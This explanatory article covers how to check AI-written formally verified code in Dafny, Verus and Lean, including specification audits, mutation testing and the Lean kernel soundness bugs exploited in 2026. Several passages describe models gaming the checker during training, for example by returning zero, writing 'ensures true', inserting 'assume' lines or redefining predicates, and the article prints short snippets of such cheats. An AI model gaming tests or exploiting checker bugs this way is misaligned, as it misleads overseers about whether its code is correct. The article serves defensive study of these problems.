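The same researchers also built VCG, a pipeline in which seven agents plan, specify, write and prove a program in Dafny and then translate it. When they audited an early version, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the reference check. They then added the check to the repair loop, so every verified component that VCG now delivers passes it.

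They tested VCG on two sets of Rust problems, using hidden tests that the agents couldn't see.

| | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust, 208 short exercises | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48% of verified) |
| VeriContest's LeetCode problems | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82% of verified) |

A weak specification is the most obvious explanation, but the problem could also be in the translation to Rust, the code that connects a program to its tests, or the tests themselves. Vempaty and colleagues didn't separate these causes. They also designed both VCG and the reference check, so the rates may not apply to other pipelines. Still, they had little reason to exaggerate their own system's failures.

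### Fixing the specification before the AI starts

An AI that can edit the specification can make any program pass, so the simplest defence is to settle the specification first and reject any change to it. Lean has a tool for this called comparator. As Lean's reference manual describes it, the process has four steps:

1. A person writes a challenge file on a trusted machine. It contains the definitions and theorem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof.
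2. The AI returns a solution file with the same theorems and their proofs.
3. comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which keeps malicious code away from the rest of the computer, and exports the proofs.
4. Outside the sandbox, comparator checks that the statements match, that the proofs use only permitted axioms, and that every chosen kernel accepts them.

The statements have to match in every definition they use. Otherwise, an AI could cheat by leaving `ensures IsLargest(a, m)` alone but changing the definition of `IsLargest` to `m >= 0`. In Tan's first training experiment, the test for cheating compared only the `requires` and `ensures` clauses, and a comparison like that would miss this change.

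The manual recommends comparator for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", but says comparator can't detect a human mistake in the challenge file.

### Running the specification on wrong answers

A good postcondition should accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Xie and colleagues tested this for VeriContest with Post2Exe, a tool that turns a Verus postcondition into an ordinary Rust program. They ran that program on both correct and wrong outputs.

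For `Largest` and the array [3, 7, 5], four outputs are enough to test both conditions:

| Output | No element exceeds it | It is in the array | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | True | True | Accept |
| 5 | False | True | Reject |
| 8 | True | False | Reject |
| 0 | False | False | Reject |

A postcondition missing the second condition would accept 8, and one missing the first would accept 5. Testing with 0 wouldn't reveal either mistake, because 0 breaks both conditions and the remaining one would still reject it. So a tester needs wrong outputs that each break only one condition.

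Xie and colleagues got many of their wrong answers from mutations, which are deliberate changes to a correct program. A language model wrote five plausible but faulty versions of each program, and the researchers kept those that passed some tests but not all. Another tool automatically made small changes to the code. If these methods didn't produce enough wrong answers, the researchers altered correct outputs directly. The median problem had 2,610 wrong answers and about 270 right ones.

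These tests helped find 60 incomplete postconditions in a benchmark of about 1,000 problems, even though human experts had already reviewed the specifications. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, or −1 for both if the number isn't there. Its postcondition accepted the answer [−9, −8], because it didn't require each position to be either −1 or non-negative.

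Post2Exe could convert only 85% of the postconditions. A program can't test a claim about every integer one by one, so people had to review the rest.

Vempaty and colleagues also ran VeriContest's checks on VCG's output. Of the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests, only 535 also passed the checks on their specifications. Some of the other 781 may have failed because a tool couldn't compare them with the reference, but many probably had the right code and a faulty specification. If someone later changes the code and breaks the program, a proof against a weak specification may still succeed.

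In principle, a proof that two specifications are equivalent would be better than tests, but such proofs have been hard for models to write. In *VERINA* (2025), more than 40% of AI-written Lean specifications passed the tests for correctness, while AI provers could confirm fewer than 4%. The researchers inspected 20 specifications that had passed the tests but had not been proved correct, and all 20 were correct. Today's provers are much stronger, so the gap has probably shrunk.

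### Running the checker on a broken program

Developers can also change the program and run the checker again. If `Largest` still verifies after a change that makes it return wrong answers, its specification has a gap.

Either result can mislead. If the checker rejects the altered program, the specification may still be weak, because the old loop invariants may simply not fit the new code. If the checker accepts it, the change may have been harmless. For example, replacing `a[i] > m` with `a[i] >= m` in `Largest` never affects the result. Google DeepMind's researchers got a clearer answer for Signal by proving that versions with old bugs violated the specification, instead of relying on a failed proof.

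### Listing what nobody proved

Even with a perfect specification, an AI can get a wrong program accepted by adding an assumption:

```dafny
  m := 0;
  assume IsLargest(a, m);
```

Dafny takes the second line as true, so the postcondition follows immediately. Verus has similar shortcuts, which Xie and colleagues ruled out by running it with the `--no-cheating` option.

In Lean, `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. The standard axioms `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` are harmless. If the list includes `sorryAx`, part of the proof is missing. A name containing `_native` means Lean ran compiled code and accepted the result. The compiler is then part of the trusted base, and external kernels can't check that step.

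Such lists don't reveal an impossible precondition. If a method requires an array to have both more than zero and fewer than zero elements, no input qualifies, so the method satisfies any postcondition. One sample input that meets the precondition rules this out.

### Four tests for AI-written Lean

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, explains what to ask before trusting such code. The questions apply equally well to proofs about programs:

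1. Does the Lean statement match the claim in words?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the standard axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

The first question can be surprisingly hard. The post gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly safe, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because its proof will succeed.

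Names and notation can mislead too. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who believe they have proved something, warns that anyone can name a statement `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Lean also lets users redefine basic notation, so a familiar-looking formula may mean something else.

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that the post counts as having Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Some of these files prove an intermediate result instead. OpenAI never claimed that the code stated the main theorem, but a reader who sees a paper and a Lean file side by side could easily assume that the file covers the whole paper.

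Definitions can make a specification much longer to read. A Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Software has the same problem when a security theorem depends on a long description of a processor or an attacker.

Compiling can also take effort. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores. He used a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete files while it compiles. The Lean community's checklist also requires the build to include the file with the main theorem, because otherwise Lean never checks it.

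In Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a website applied the four questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and 13 English statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. The kernels could not have found those 13 errors because they don't check the English text.

### When the checker is wrong

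On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that seemed to refute the Collatz conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

The refutation was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel failed to check part of certain unusual data type definitions. An earlier stage catches the error in ordinary Lean code, but a program could bypass that stage by sending a definition straight to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug on 28 July with a short proof of a false statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day.

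nanoda did make the check that Lean's kernel had missed, but Kumar had used a week-old version with a different bug, and the file exploited both bugs at once. The current version of nanoda had already fixed its own. lean4lean, another checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because it copied that part of the design.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, questions whether independent kernels are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent kernel had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. To use an independent kernel, a proof assistant has to store complete proofs, which take up a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. Isabelle doesn't need to store proofs because only its kernel's rules can create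 theorems.

Better evidence for using independent kernels came three weeks later. *Lean 4.33.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), the release notes of 21 August, lists several more ways to make Lean's kernel accept a false statement. OpenAI's internal models helped find some of them.

| Flaw in Lean's official kernel | Would nanoda have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Remembering earlier comparisons in an unsafe way | Yes, it rejected both of the exploits that an OpenAI agent wrote |
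| Memory corruption in Lean's runtime | Yes, it doesn't use that runtime |
| A faulty test for whether an expression is a logical statement | No, it accepted the false proof too |

So a second kernel would have stopped some but not all of these attacks. It is most useful when it shares little code and design with the official one. An accidental error is unlikely to get past two separately written kernels, but an attacker can look for one bug in each and combine them, as in Kumar's file.

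By October, Lean shipped with four additional kernels, and `lake check --paranoid` rechecks a project with all of them. One is con-leche, the kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. According to de Moura, "consistent" here means that everything con-leche accepts is true in a mathematical model built from sets, provided set theory itself is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's source code, but not in Lean's compiler or runtime. The Rust translation, con-ron, removes much of that risk, since a bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to appear in Rust's as well.

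Only software has checked the proof of con-leche's consistency, and that software includes the official kernel, which con-leche is supposed to back up. In theory, a bug in the official kernel could have made it accept an invalid proof, but this would do harm only if the invalid proof hid a second bug, in con-leche.

### What a model learns from a checker

People worry that AI agents will look for kernel bugs instead of writing proofs. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. But models have exploited weak specifications without being asked, as Tan's model did when it returned zero for the cowbell task.

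The training method makes this hard to avoid. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at such a task, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. In seven, it works on the real problem but doesn't complete the proof. In the eighth, it writes code that returns zero, which passes. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. By the formula given earlier, the shortcut gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each serious attempt gets about −0.4. Training therefore makes the shortcut more likely and the serious attempts less likely.

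Tan's model also took the shortcut of calling the specification's own function, which gives the right result but teaches the model nothing about writing verified code. Tan inspected only five tasks in detail, so nobody knows what share of the model's higher score came from shortcuts. The warning signs were that the model's answers to those tasks quickly became shorter and then barely changed from one stage of training to the next.

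A model that writes both the code and its specification can always pass the checker with `ensures true`. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that training can encourage this because an empty specification that verifies earns more reward than a serious one that fails. Its system gives no reward for specifications such as `ensures true` or `requires false`, or for any response that adds assumptions or changes the program. Banning particular phrases isn't enough, because `ensures m == m` is just as empty. The reward also has to depend on whether the specification rejects wrong answers.

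A rising acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is getting better at doing what it's asked to do. People who oversee AI systems also need measures that the model wasn't trained on, such as hidden tests, fresh sets of wrong answers, and a sample of specifications that a person has read. Adding one of these measures to the reward may improve training, but the model can then learn to exploit it too, so developers should keep some of them out of training.
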